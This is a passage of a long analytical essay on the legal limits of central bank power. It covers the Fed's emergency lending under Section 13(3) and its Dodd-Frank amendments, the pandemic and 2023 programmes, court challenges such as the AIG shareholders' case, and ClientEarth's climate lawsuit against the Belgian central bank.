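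On 16 September 2008 the Fed offered the insurer American International Group (AIG) a credit line of up to $85 billion. The Fed reasoned that AIG's insurance subsidiaries were worth enough to secure the loan. AIG pledged its assets, including its shares in those subsidiaries, and gave the government a stake of almost 80%. Shareholders later sued over the stake.

Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, had filed for bankruptcy the day before. Fed officials later said they had lacked the legal power to save it because it did not have enough good assets to secure the loan it needed. The economist Laurence Ball has since argued that it had enough. Section 13(3) could not settle the matter, because the security only had to satisfy the Reserve Bank. A Reserve Bank could accept a generous valuation or insist on a cautious one depending on whether it wanted to lend, so outsiders found it hard to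 tell whether the Fed had been unable to save Lehman or had chosen not to.

The Fed also gave special help to Citigroup and Bank of America. It opened six broader facilities, which are standing offers to lend on set terms to anyone who qualifies, and lent through five of them. Credit under Section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Borrowers repaid all of it with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion, over half of it from AIG.

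These profits contradict the common claim that the rescue loans cost taxpayers money, but they do not prove that the loans were safe when the Fed made them or that the Fed should have been choosing which firms survived. Some of the loans exposed taxpayers to more risk than ordinary loans to banks. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed at the time, defended the AIG rescue as necessary because no other federal body could have put capital into the company. Cachanosky, in *Warsh Or Not, The Fed’s Next Chair Will Inherit Too Much Power*, replies that "perceived necessity doesn't grant legitimacy". He is right that a need for action does not create a legal power, but in 2008 the statute already gave the Fed a power broad enough to make the loans at least arguably lawful.

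### What Section 1101 changed

Congress responded in July 2010 with Section 1101 of the Dodd-Frank Act, its main financial reform law after the crisis. Labonte and Murphy (2016) set out the section's clauses in *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending*. The section kept the old conditions on emergencies, votes and the lack of other credit.

Congress struck "individual, partnership, or corporation". The Fed may now make emergency loans only to a "participant in any program or facility with broad-based eligibility", so it must offer credit to a class of borrowers. The loans must be intended to provide liquidity, or ready cash, to the financial system, not to aid a failing financial company.

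Congress aimed two prohibitions at rescues like those of 2008. A programme does not count as broad-based if it takes assets off the balance sheet of "a single and specific company", as the Fed did for Bear Stearns, or if its purpose is to help such a company avoid bankruptcy, as with AIG.

The Fed must also keep insolvent borrowers out of its emergency lending programs. Economists usually call a firm insolvent when its debts exceed its assets, but the Act applies the term to firms already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. A firm with debts far above its assets could still qualify if it was not in such a proceeding.

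The collateral clause requires the Reserve Banks to assign every pledged asset a lendable value, which is the amount they will lend against it, and to hold enough collateral to protect taxpayers from losses. If bonds worth $100 million have a lendable value of $90 million, their price can fall by a tenth before the loan is at risk. The Act does not specify how large this margin must be.

The Fed cannot start an emergency lending programme without the approval of the Treasury Secretary, whom the president appoints and can dismiss. This gives an elected government a veto, which no government has over the ECB. But a government that wants a rescue will not use its veto. The Treasury supported the rescues of Bear Stearns and AIG, so the clause would not have prevented either.

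Within seven days of authorising a programme, the Fed must send Congress details of the borrowers, amounts, interest and collateral, and update them every 30 days. The public learns the borrowers' names up to a year after the programme ends. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, must examine the programmes. The reporting can go on for years. The Federal Reserve's *2026 Reports to Congress Pursuant to Section 13(3)* (2026) include one from May 2026 on a pandemic programme. Disclosure lets outsiders check who benefited, but it may also deter borrowers, who fear that a Fed loan will make them look weak.

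### How vague words became tests

Congress left the Fed to write the detailed rules, in consultation with the Treasury. The Fed's draft of December 2013 mostly repeated the words of the Act. Fewer than a dozen people and organisations commented, but most wanted changes.

The commenters' best-known objection was to the phrase "a single and specific company". They feared that a programme for "as few as two firms" would count as broad-based, according to *Final amendments to the emergency lending provisions to implement the Dodd-Frank Act*, a memo by the Fed's lawyers (Alvarez, Schaffer and colleagues, 2015). The Fed could then have rescued Bear Stearns and AIG by putting both into one programme. The final rule, which the Board approved on 30 November 2015, closed this gap and several others.

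| Question | Draft of 2013 | Final rule of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| When is a programme broad-based? | When it does not serve to rescue "a single and specific company" | When at least five borrowers are eligible, it serves an identifiable market or sector of the financial system, and its purpose is not to save any number of specific firms |
| Who is insolvent? | A firm in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding | Also a firm that has generally not paid its undisputed debts in the past 90 days, or that the Fed finds insolvent on other evidence |
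| What interest applies? | A rate that the Board sets | A penalty rate, above the market rate in normal times |
| When does the programme end? | After periodic reviews, with no fixed date | After one year, unless five Board members and the Treasury Secretary renew it, with a review every six months |
| What if a borrower knowingly lies about its solvency? | No special penalty | The whole loan falls due at once and the Fed refers the case to law enforcement |

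The five-borrower test counts every firm eligible to borrow, whether or not it does, so it mainly prevents the crudest evasions. Suppose one large insurer is failing and the Fed offers loans to all insurers with more than $500 billion of assets. If six insurers qualify, the programme passes the numerical test even if only the failing one borrows. The programme is still unlawful if its purpose is to save that insurer, but the Fed could say that it wanted to calm the whole insurance market. A reviewer would then have to decide whether to believe the stated purpose, and European judges faced the same difficulty with the ECB's bond purchases.

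The 90-day test is easy to apply but identifies few failing firms in time. A financial firm can pay every bill until the day its lenders refuse to renew their loans, so it may pass the test just before it collapses. The Fed's power to find a firm insolvent is more useful because the Fed can look at audited accounts and other documents. However, the Fed may also rely on a written statement by the borrower's chief executive that the firm is not in bankruptcy and has been paying its debts. The Fed defended this, arguing that a binding statement helps it lend quickly when many borrowers need credit in a panic.

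The penalty rate is supposed to make a programme shrink by itself. If firms normally borrow at 3% and panic drives the market rate to 9%, the Fed might charge 5%. Borrowing at 5% helps firms during the panic, but once the market rate returns to 3%, they have no reason to keep borrowing from the Fed.

The Fed rejected a proposal that it commit to seeking a joint resolution of Congress before lending, because the Dodd-Frank Act required something similar for certain emergency actions by the deposit insurer but not for lending under Section 13(3). It also refused to limit the types of collateral or require independent valuations, and pointed to the Reserve Banks' experience in valuing assets. The Fed therefore still decides how much security is enough, although the Lehman decision had depended on that condition.

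### The pandemic programmes

In the spring of 2020 the Fed used the amended power on a large scale. Cachanosky counts five new programmes and four revived from 2008, one of them in revised form. The St. Louis Fed's *The Fed’s Emergency Lending Powers Explained* lists smaller businesses, money market funds, consumer lending, companies and municipalities among the intended beneficiaries. On 9 April the Treasury and the Fed announced programmes to provide up to $2.3 trillion, according to a memo by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2021).

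The Dodd-Frank tests did not prevent the Fed from buying corporate bonds. One programme could buy new bonds directly from any company with a good enough credit rating and substantial operations in the United States, and another could buy such companies' bonds from investors. Far more than five companies qualified, and the purpose was not to save any particular one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, an overview for the Congress that began in 2025, finds "few practical limitations" on the Fed's powers under Section 13(3), apart from the provisions against bailing out a failing firm.

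In March 2020 Congress in effect approved the Fed's lending beyond the financial system. The CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law, provided between $454 billion and $500 billion to back the Fed's programmes, including lending to businesses, states and municipalities, although it also declared that the applicable requirements of Section 13(3) still held. Section 13(3) had itself begun as a power to lend to ordinary businesses. Critics object that the new programmes went well beyond the financial system, but Cachanosky goes too far in arguing that the Fed gave credit to borrowers "Congress never authorized it to support".

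The Treasury's money changed how the rule on collateral worked. In several programmes, the Treasury agreed to absorb the first losses. If it puts up $10 billion, the Fed lends $100 billion and borrowers fail to repay $6 billion, the Treasury loses $6 billion and the Fed loses nothing. The Fed's loans are then well protected because taxpayers bear the first losses. This let the Fed take risks that its own collateral rules might have ruled out, though Congress invited it to do so with CARES Act money.

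Businesses and other borrowers borrowed much less than the announced sums. Credit outstanding peaked at nearly $200 billion in April 2020 and stayed around $100 billion for the rest of the year. A promise to lend can calm a market before many people borrow, much as the announcement of OMT did, so low use does not show that the programmes failed.

### How the programmes ended

In November 2020 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the programmes that relied on CARES Act money, although the Fed said publicly that it would have preferred to keep them all. Those programmes stopped at the end of December. By the following August, the secondary-market corporate bond programme had sold its holdings or let them mature.

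Congress then made the closure harder to reverse. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Response to COVID-19*, the December 2020 spending law (Public Law 116-260) prohibited the Fed from reopening its CARES Act programmes for corporate bonds, municipal debt and loans to medium-sized firms (the Main Street Lending Program). The law also barred the Treasury from using its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve it can spend without a new vote, to back a programme that is "the same as" one of these. Some Republicans had wanted to ban similar programmes too. The narrower wording leaves the Fed free to try a programme with different terms, but nobody has tested how different they would need to be.

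This episode is the best evidence that the 2010 limits can constrain the Fed. The Fed wanted to continue the programmes and could not, because Mnuchin withheld his consent. But his decision had little to do with whether the programmes were within the Fed's mandate. A government can use the veto to stop lawful lending it dislikes, and it can also approve lending of doubtful legality.

The same Congressional Research Service analysis warns of a risk to the Fed's independence. When a crisis drags on, borrowers who were short of cash may become unable to repay, and lending to them starts to resemble public spending. Decisions about public spending belong to elected politicians, who would have good reason to demand more control over the Fed if it made those decisions itself.

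### The Bank Term Funding Program

In March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw money from Silicon Valley Bank. Rising interest rates had cut the market value of its bonds, and it had to sell some at a loss. Many other banks held bonds that had also lost value. The Fed used Section 13(3) to create the Bank Term Funding Program, which let banks borrow for up to a year against the face value of their bonds, even if the market price was lower.

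A bank might have $6 billion of capital and hold government bonds with a face value of $50 billion that would sell for $42 billion. Selling all the bonds would lose it $8 billion and wipe out its capital. Under the programme, it could instead borrow $50 billion against them and wait. It would also pass the legal test of solvency, because it is paying its debts and nobody has started insolvency proceedings against it.

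It is debatable whether this met the requirement of sufficient collateral. In the example, the Fed lends $8 billion more than the bonds would fetch and relies on the bank's other assets, plus money the Treasury had set aside, to cover the difference. In the Fed's favour, government bonds repay their full face value at maturity, so the main danger was that a run would force banks to sell early. But the loans lasted at most a year, and many of the bonds matured much later.

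The penalty rate did not always work as intended. Late in 2023, market rates fell, and banks could borrow from the programme for less than the Fed paid them on their deposits. Lending grew even though the panic was over, until the Fed raised the rate on new loans in January 2024. Loans peaked at $168 billion, and the programme stopped making new loans that March.

Some of the most controversial loans of 2023 came through the discount window, not Section 13(3). On 15 March discount window lending reached $295.7 billion, a record in nominal dollars. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of it went first to the three large banks that failed and then to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the government's deposit insurer, which was winding them up. Section 13(3)'s ban on helping failing firms does not cover the discount window, so the Fed could lend to a failing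 bank even though it could not have lent to a failing insurer.

### Do the limits prevent bailouts or disable the Fed?

Jeb Hensarling, the Republican who chaired the House Financial Services Committee in 2015, said the final rule was "leaving the door wide open to future taxpayer-funded bailouts". The House passed bills to tighten Section 13(3) further in that Congress and the next, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, thought such limits would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". Her successor, Jerome Powell, also opposed them because he thought the Fed needed to respond flexibly.

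They disagreed partly because it is hard to tell a firm that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 billion, including $10 billion in cash, and debts of $95 billion, so it is solvent with capital of $5 billion. If $30 billion of its debts fall due this week and nobody will lend to it, it must raise another $20 billion. If buyers pay only 80% of what the assets are worth, it has to sell $25 billion of them and loses $5 billion, which uses up all its capital. A loan from the Fed would keep it solvent. But if its assets were worth only $90 billion, the same loan would prop up an insolvent firm, and in a panic nobody may know which figure is right.

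Supporters of strict limits can reply that a central bank known to rescue large firms encourages them to take risks. Dodd-Frank also weakened Bernanke's defence of the AIG loan by creating a procedure for the FDIC to take over and wind up a large failing financial company. The authorities no longer have to choose between a Fed rescue and an ordinary bankruptcy.

Experience since 2010 does not fully support either side. The existing limits did not stop the Fed from acting quickly in 2020 and 2023, which weakens the claim that any restriction is crippling. But neither crisis forced it to decide whether to rescue a single large firm outside banking, as AIG did, so nobody knows how the ban would work in that case. The law has changed the form of emergency support more than its amount. The Fed did not use Section 13(3) to lend to one chosen firm in either crisis, and to that extent Hensarling's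 fear has not come true. But investors have learned that the Fed may support whole markets, which can also encourage them to take risks.

### Proposals in 2026

Members of Congress have continued to propose limits on the Fed's discretion. Kevin Warsh, who succeeded Powell in 2026, criticised past bailouts at his first congressional appearance as chair but did not rule out intervening again (Williams, *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*, July 2026). Even a promise not to intervene would not have bound the rest of the Board or a later chair.

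Some recent bills concern only the discount window, the Fed's ordinary lending to banks. On 9 February the House passed the *Bringing the Discount Window into the 21st Century Act*, which would require the Fed to review and improve that lending, according to Congress Docket. The bill does not change Section 13(3).

The *No Bailout for Crypto Act*, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate with five co-sponsors on 19 March 2026, would change who can use emergency lending. According to a summary from Durbin's office, it would restrict access to any Section 13(3) programme for the crypto industry and for other financial institutions' digital asset business. It would not affect the Fed's ordinary lending to banks. Unlike Dodd-Frank, which restricts how the Fed may lend, the bill would exclude a particular line of business. Such a rule is simpler to check, but a bank that runs short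 of cash because of both crypto and mortgage losses would be difficult to classify.

On 29 October Representatives Maxine Waters and Greg Casar and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution against bailouts of artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) reports that it urges the government to rule out emergency lending to insolvent AI firms, and that Senator Adam Schiff planned a resolution of his own. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that the House resolution compares AI borrowing with the housing bubble before 2008 and opposes extra help for financial institutions that face collapse because of their exposure to AI.

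The House resolution is not binding, so adopting it would not amend Section 13(3). That section already bars the Fed from lending to an insolvent AI company or setting up a programme to save one from bankruptcy. In a general panic, the Fed could still try to support a whole credit market in which AI companies and their lenders borrow, if the Treasury Secretary agreed.

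## Why do American courts seldom rule on the Fed's powers?

If the Fed violated Section 13(3) by lending to an insolvent company, it is unclear who could sue. Taxpayers, rival firms and members of Congress might object, but American judges would dismiss many of their suits without deciding whether the loan was lawful. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Fed had exceeded its powers in the AIG rescue. Brookings' *Starr v. United States ruling favors legality over expediency* described this as the first time a court had decisively rebuked one of the government's recent responses to a financial crisis. An appeals court vacated the ruling two years later.

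### Whose injury counts?

A plaintiff must meet three requirements to have standing in an American federal court, which Chief Judge Prost (2017) lists in her opinion on the AIG appeal, *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*. The plaintiff must have an actual or imminent injury that is concrete and particular to them, the conduct at issue must have caused it, and a favourable ruling must be likely to remedy it. These rules exclude generalized grievances, which are complaints about harm that the whole public shares equally. A voter who objects only that the Fed has exceeded the powers Congress gave it therefore lacks standing, although a similar complaint about the ECB can reach Germany's Constitutional Court.

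A large number of victims does not by itself rule out a case. Prost points out that an injury can be widely shared and still particular to each victim, as when one fraud costs thousands of people money. A firm that pays more for its loans after the Fed raises interest rates has lost money, but it may be unable to show that an unlawful act caused the loss. In *Committee for Monetary Reform v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System*, more than 800 businesses and individuals said that the Fed's money supply policies had harmed them. They argued that the Constitution did not allow some of the officials who set those policies to hold that power. The federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs could not show that officials chosen in another way would have set a different policy.

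Causation is easier to show when the Fed has no power to act, because the Fed would not have acted if it had followed the law. But an unlawful loan mainly benefits the borrower, and the people who lose from it are hard to identify. A competitor of the borrower is probably best placed to sue. In 1970 the Supreme Court let data-processing companies challenge a federal ruling that allowed banks to compete with them. A solvent insurer might similarly argue that a cheap Fed loan had helped a failing rival undercut it.

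### Raichle and the discount rate

Judges' reluctance to review monetary policy itself goes back to the stock market boom of the 1920s. In *Raichle v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, considered a complaint by Frank Raichle, an investor who had borrowed money to buy securities. He alleged that in 1928 the New York Fed had set out to reduce loans to stock market investors by selling securities, raising its lending rate to banks three times, spreading "propaganda" about a shortage of money and pressing banks to call in loans. Raichle said that more expensive credit and falling share prices had cost him more than $3,000.

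Judge Augustus Hand (1929) first checked whether the Fed had the powers it had used. The Federal Reserve Act expressly allowed it to sell securities and set rates, and did not oblige it to lend. Raichle's better argument was that the Fed was using lawful tools to push down share prices, when the Act required it to set rates "with a view of accommodating commerce and business". Hand answered that reducing stock market loans might be the best way to accommodate business, and that the Fed could make that judgment so long as it acted in good faith. The EU court later treated the ECB's stated aims in a similar way, but Hand left almost no room for a closer check.

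He called judicial review of the Fed's market sales and discount rates "an unthinkable burden upon any banking system". Conditions in the money market could change from hour to hour, so a problem would usually be over long before a court had identified it. That is a strong reason for judges not to set interest rates, but a weaker one for them not to decide whether the Fed had a particular power, because even a ruling made years later would guide the Fed's next decision.

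Hand dismissed the suit because Raichle had not also sued the Federal Reserve Board, which supervised the New York Fed. He discussed the merits only in case a higher court disagreed with him about that, so his remarks on them were not strictly necessary to the result. He did not rule on the Fed's argument that such disputes are political and that no court may decide them.

### Members of Congress who sued

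Members of Congress sued next, challenging the makeup of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which directs the Fed's purchases and sales of securities. The president appoints seven of its twelve members, the governors on the Fed's Board, with the Senate's consent. The other five are presidents of regional Reserve Banks, who take office without a Senate vote. The challengers argued that this violated the Constitution's rules on appointing federal officers. Their cases concerned who may exercise the Fed's power, not how far it extends, but they show how judges treat elected politicians as plaintiffs.

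Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin, sued both as a legislator and as an owner of bonds. The appeals court in Washington held that he had standing in neither role, over a dissent by its chief judge (Tamm, in *Reuss v. Balles*). Senator Donald Riegle had a stronger claim, because the Senate, unlike the House, votes on appointments. The same court accepted that he had standing but still dismissed his suit (Robb, 1981, in *Riegle v. Federal Open Market Committee*). A later ruling, *The Honorable Helen Chenoweth v. Clinton*, summarises the doctrine as holding that a legislator who "could obtain substantial relief from his fellow legislators" should seek it in Congress.

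Senator John Melcher of Montana got further because Greene (1986), in *Melcher v. Federal Open Market Committee*, considered his claim and upheld the way the five members are chosen. The Fed had wanted no ruling, but Bradfield and Oltman (1986) told the committee in *Status Report #3 on Melcher FOMC Case* that an appeal panel had refused to order Greene to dismiss the suit. But the appeals court ordered the dismissal in 1987, leaving the constitutional question without an authoritative answer.

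The Supreme Court made such suits even harder in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), when it held that six members of Congress could not challenge a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The Court reasoned that any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole, not on the members personally.

Courts can reasonably turn away legislators who think the Fed has misread a statute, because Congress can rewrite the statute. Turning them away makes less sense when they claim, as Senators Riegle and Melcher did, that Congress itself has violated the Constitution, because a senator in the minority then has to seek help from colleagues who support the arrangement being challenged.

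### The AIG shareholders' case

The AIG shareholders had a specific loss, because the company gave the government 79.9% of its equity in return for the 2008 loan. In *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Thomas Wheeler (2015) found the other terms harsh as well. AIG had to replace its chief executive and pay 12% interest, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley could borrow at 3.25% to 3.5%. This is the only time the government has taken equity for a Section 13(3) loan. It later sold the shares at a profit that Wheeler put at $22.7 billion.

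Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in 2011. Maurice Greenberg, who had run AIG until 2005, controlled Starr, and almost 275,000 other shareholders joined the case. Starr mainly claimed that the government had made an illegal exaction, meaning it had taken property without legal authority. Alternatively, it argued that the government had lawfully taken private property and owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The two claims could not both be true, because the second required the government's act to be authorised.

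Over 37 days, Wheeler heard 36 witnesses, including Ben Bernanke and two former Treasury secretaries. He also made the government hand over its internal legal advice on Section 13(3) and guidance from the New York Fed's crisis manual, known as the "Doomsday Book". In one email, a lawyer advising the New York Fed wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". No EU court has examined the ECB's bond purchases in this way.

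Wheeler ruled that the Fed had no power to take the shares. Section 13(3) let it make a loan and charge interest but did not mention equity. The Fed also has "incidental powers" to carry on the business of banking, but Wheeler held that it could use these only to carry out the powers Congress had given it. Federal law also did not allow a Reserve Bank to take over and run a private company.

Judge Evan Wallach, who sat on the appeal, disagreed in a separate opinion published with Prost's. He noted that a loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the Reserve Bank, which in his view left the bank free to accept shares as security. But a lender gives security back when the borrower repays, and the government was entitled to keep these shares. Wallach also relied on a rule that lets ordinary national banks take a share in a borrower's profits, or a right to buy its stock, in return for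 a loan. That rule forbids the bank to exercise the right to buy stock, so it offers little support for a lender that took voting control. Wheeler had the better reading, though the statute did not expressly settle the question.

### A breach without damages

Starr won on the law but received no damages. Wheeler found that AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and that its shareholders would most likely have lost everything, so the unlawful condition had not left them worse off.

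Whether the rescue cost AIG's shareholders money depends on what one compares it with. Suppose AIG was worth nothing without a loan and $50 billion with one. Shareholders who kept a fifth of the company then had $10 billion, whereas in a bankruptcy they would have had nothing. If the Fed had made the same loan without demanding equity, they would have had the full $50 billion, so the demand cost them $40 billion.

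Wheeler used bankruptcy as the comparison because earlier cases required plaintiffs to show what their property would have been worth without the government's action. That is fair if the Fed would have refused to lend without the shares, since it had no duty to lend. But it also means the Fed can attach an unlawful condition to any rescue and pay nothing for it if the borrower would otherwise have failed. Wheeler called this "a troubling feature". He mentioned returning the government's profit to the shareholders as another possible remedy, but Starr had not based its claim on that.

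Both sides appealed. In May 2017 the appeals court held that Starr should not have had a trial on the equity claim. Prost applied the law of Delaware, where AIG is incorporated. Under that law, a court asks who suffered the harm and who would receive any compensation. If AIG had issued shares for too little, or without any legal basis, AIG was the victim, and each shareholder lost only because the company did. The claim therefore belonged to AIG, whose board had declined to sue.

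Starr replied that Delaware law lets minority shareholders sue directly when a controlling shareholder issues itself too many shares. Prost held that this exception did not apply because the government was an outside lender when it obtained the equity. A lender does not owe a borrower's shareholders the duties of a controlling owner, even if the borrower is desperate and the lender can dictate terms.

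The court vacated Wheeler's ruling on the equity and said it did not need to decide whether Section 13(3) permitted the stake. On 26 March 2018, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

In ordinary business disputes, this rule stops thousands of shareholders from each suing over one loss to their company. In *Starr*, it also let a private company's board decide whether any court would rule on the limits of the Fed's power, and a company that owes its survival to the Fed has little reason to sue over the terms of its rescue. Congress has not settled whether the Fed may take equity in return for such loans, either. Prost notes that a law of October 2008 required the Fed to report any potential equity it received for them. Legislators evidently knew that the Fed might take equity, but requiring the Fed to report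 equity does not authorise the Fed to take it.

### Does *Loper Bright* change this?

Until 2024, federal agencies also had an advantage in cases that did reach a judge. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can consider the agency's view, and they must respect any discretion Congress has given it, but they decide where that discretion ends.

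| Question about the Fed | Effect of *Loper Bright* |
|---|---|
| May it demand a borrower's shares in return for a loan? | A court would decide without deferring to the Fed |
| Which programmes are "broad-based"? | Congress told the Fed to write the rules, so it keeps some freedom, but a court would set the outer limits |
| Is a borrower's collateral worth enough? | Little, because the Act leaves valuation largely to the Fed |
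| Should interest rates rise? | None, because this is an economic judgment |
| May this plaintiff sue? | None |

A dispute over debit card fees shows how much the change can matter. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Fed to keep the fees that shops pay on debit card purchases "reasonable and proportional" to the cost of each transaction. In 2011 the Fed set a cap of 21 cents plus 0.05% of the price, or 23 cents on a purchase of $40. Retailers objected that the Fed had counted costs the statute excluded. An appeals court upheld the rule in 2014, relying on *Chevron*. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, later brought a new challenge, and three days after *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court ruled that it had sued in time. In August 2025 a federal judge in North Dakota held that the Fed had exceeded its authority and struck down the rule, but he suspended his order to allow an appeal.

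A court that interprets the statute for itself may still side with the Fed. In October 2025 the appeals court in Denver ruled two to one against Custodia, a Wyoming digital-asset bank that wanted an account at the Fed. The majority read the statute as allowing Reserve Banks to refuse such accounts even to eligible banks.

Corner Post had paid the fees and Custodia had applied for the account, so both could point to an injury of their own. *Loper Bright* therefore matters most when the Fed regulates firms or provides services to them. No American court appears to have used it against an interest rate decision, a bond purchase or an emergency loan. (Recent litigation over the president's power to remove Fed officials raises a separate question.)

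### Is Congress a better check than a court?

American judges can stay out of these disputes more easily than European ones, because Congress can correct both the Fed and the courts by passing a law. That is hard, since a bill normally needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, and then the president's signature. Changing the EU treaties is far harder, because every member state must agree, so in practice only judges can adapt the EU's rules to tools that the drafters of the Maastricht Treaty did not foresee.

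Congress has also been somewhat faster than the courts. It rewrote Section 13(3) 22 months after the AIG loan, while the EU court took 33 months to rule on OMT and Wheeler took almost seven years to rule on AIG. But the Fed did not finish the detailed rules until 2015, so the full process took longer than Wheeler's ruling.

It is less clear whether legislators or judges have the advantage in expertise. Legislators can hold hearings, order audits and choose a sensible rule without settling whether an earlier rescue was lawful. Judges have to rely on the evidence the parties bring them. Wheeler's trial shows that this evidence can be very good when a court can question officials under oath and read their files. The EU court's difficulty in checking the ECB was therefore partly procedural.

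Congress has the best claim to democratic authority because it wrote the Fed's mandate and answers to voters for it. But Congress can also punish the Fed for lawful decisions it dislikes. Courts protect a central bank's independence better because they need a legal reason to intervene. The EU court can also claim to enforce treaties that every member state ratified, though voters have almost no way to correct the court if it misreads them.

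Statutes also tend to produce clearer rules. A bank's lawyers can tell fairly quickly whether five borrowers are eligible for a programme, but nobody can say with confidence when the economic effects of a bond purchase become "direct". Still, Congress left important words vague, and the Fed's power to take equity remains uncertain after *Starr*. A clear rule is of limited use if nobody has standing to enforce it. In Germany, almost any voter can start a case, but the limits European law sets are hard to state.

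Neither legislatures nor courts are likely to stop a central bank in the middle of a panic. In the spring of 2020 Congress backed the Fed's programmes, and the German judges left the ECB's pandemic measures alone. The two systems differ more afterwards. Congress narrowed the Fed's powers after 2008. The EU court's approval of OMT, by contrast, became a precedent that the ECB could rely on when it designed later programmes, and no legislature could withdraw it by an ordinary vote.

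## Can courts make central banks act on climate change?

In April 2021 ClientEarth, an environmental group that works through the courts, sued the National Bank of Belgium for buying polluters' bonds without considering the climate. Unlike the lawsuits over bond purchases and emergency loans, this one accused a central bank of doing too little. Freshfields' *ClientEarth withdraws lawsuit against the Belgian National Bank* describes the case as the first against a central bank over alleged climate failings.

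### ClientEarth's case in Brussels

The Belgian bank was one of six national central banks that bought bonds under the Corporate Sector Purchase Programme (CSPP), which the ECB set up in 2016 to make borrowing cheaper for companies. German complainants had attacked the same programme as a hidden subsidy for big firms. According to ClientEarth's research, the bonds were worth €266 billion in total, and companies in carbon-intensive sectors had issued more than half of them. These companies included Shell and the Italian oil company Eni.

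ClientEarth's real target was the ECB's decision to create the programme, but it had little hope of challenging that decision directly in the EU courts, which impose a two-month deadline and strict rules on standing. So it sued in Brussels under a 1993 Belgian law that lets environmental groups ask a judge to stop breaches of environmental law, and asked the court to refer the question of the programme's validity to the EU Court of Justice. If the EU court found the programme invalid, the Belgian central bank would have no legal basis for its purchases.

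ClientEarth based its claim mainly on Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU to integrate environmental protection into its policies, and on a similar duty in Article 37 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also cited the rights to life and to private and family life, the ECB's own objectives and the duty to give reasons. It argued that the ECB had designed the programme without assessing how the purchases would affect the climate. A year earlier, the German court had found a comparable fault in the PSPP, ruling that the ECB had not shown that it weighed the side effects.

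The Brussels court dismissed the case on 1 December 2021 and refused to refer it. Linklaters' *Does the ECB’s quantitative easing programme fuel climate change?* sets out its three reasons:

- Most of the provisions that ClientEarth cited were not environmental laws in the sense of the 1993 Act. The right to life, for example, may give rise to environmental duties, but that does not make it an environmental law.
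- Articles 11 and 37 did count as environmental laws, but private parties could not rely on them directly, because they only state goals that more precise rules must put into practice.
- Even if ClientEarth could rely on them, it had not shown a clear violation. No specific rule told the ECB or the Belgian bank to take the environment into account in its decisions, and buying a polluter's bonds harms the environment only indirectly.

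ClientEarth said in *Questions on legality of ECB lending remain after climate case ruling* (2021) that it had lost "on procedural grounds", but Linklaters reads the judgment as finding the claims unfounded on their merits. Each account is partly right. The judge did not decide whether the CSPP was valid, and much of the reasoning concerned what the 1993 Act covers. But the judge also rejected the core of ClientEarth's argument, that the central banks had a specific duty to consider the environment.

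The judgment's reasoning on indirect harm is its weakest part. The programme was meant to help companies borrow, and the central banks could buy many of the bonds directly from the issuers. An oil company that borrowed cheaply and drilled more wells was using the programme as the ECB intended. The point about the missing rule is stronger, but it depends on what EU law requires, which the EU court was better placed to decide.

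### Why the case ended without an answer

ClientEarth appealed in January 2022. In July the ECB decided to take climate change into account in its corporate bond holdings. It explained in September that the central banks would tilt their purchases towards companies with better climate scores. The scores depended on past emissions, targets for reducing them and the quality of climate reporting. ClientEarth said in *We’re withdrawing our case against the Belgian National Bank* (2022), published on 29 November, that this remedied the specific illegality it had alleged.

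The group also claimed that its case had "forced the ECB to confront" the legality of funding polluters. The lawsuit probably added pressure, but the ECB was already working on the subject. Its 2021 strategy review, which committed it to taking account of climate change, had begun in January 2020, more than a year before ClientEarth sued.

The reform also achieved less than ClientEarth might have hoped. The tilt worked only while the central banks were buying bonds, and in July 2023, nine months after it began, they stopped reinvesting the proceeds of maturing bonds under the wider asset purchase programme, which included the CSPP. By withdrawing its case, ClientEarth had given up its chance of an EU court ruling that would have applied to later programmes.

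### Is the secondary objective a duty or a permission?

The treaty says that the ECB "shall support" the EU's general economic policies, without prejudice to price stability. On one reading, "shall" creates a legal duty. Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, has called this secondary objective "a duty, not an option", and a July 2025 speech published by the ECB described euro area central banks as "obliged" to support those policies. The Veblen Institute's *Stability through sustainability*, a campaigners' manifesto, concludes that the ECB must support the European Green Deal, the EU's main climate programme.

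On the narrower reading, the clause permits the ECB to support the EU's policies when doing so is compatible with price stability, but leaves it to choose whether and how. Those policies can also conflict. The EU wants lower emissions, but it also wants growth, full employment and affordable energy, and the treaty does not rank these aims. A judge who ordered the ECB to favour the climate over jobs would be imposing a ranking that the treaty does not contain.

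The two readings give different answers in fewer cases than the dispute suggests.

| Choice facing the ECB | If the objective is a duty | If it is a permission |
|---|---|---|
| Two bond portfolios raise inflation equally, and one funds less pollution | It must choose the cleaner one or justify the other | It may choose either |
| The cleaner portfolio would leave inflation too low | It must put price stability first | The same |
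| The EU has no policy on the matter | It has nothing to support | The same |

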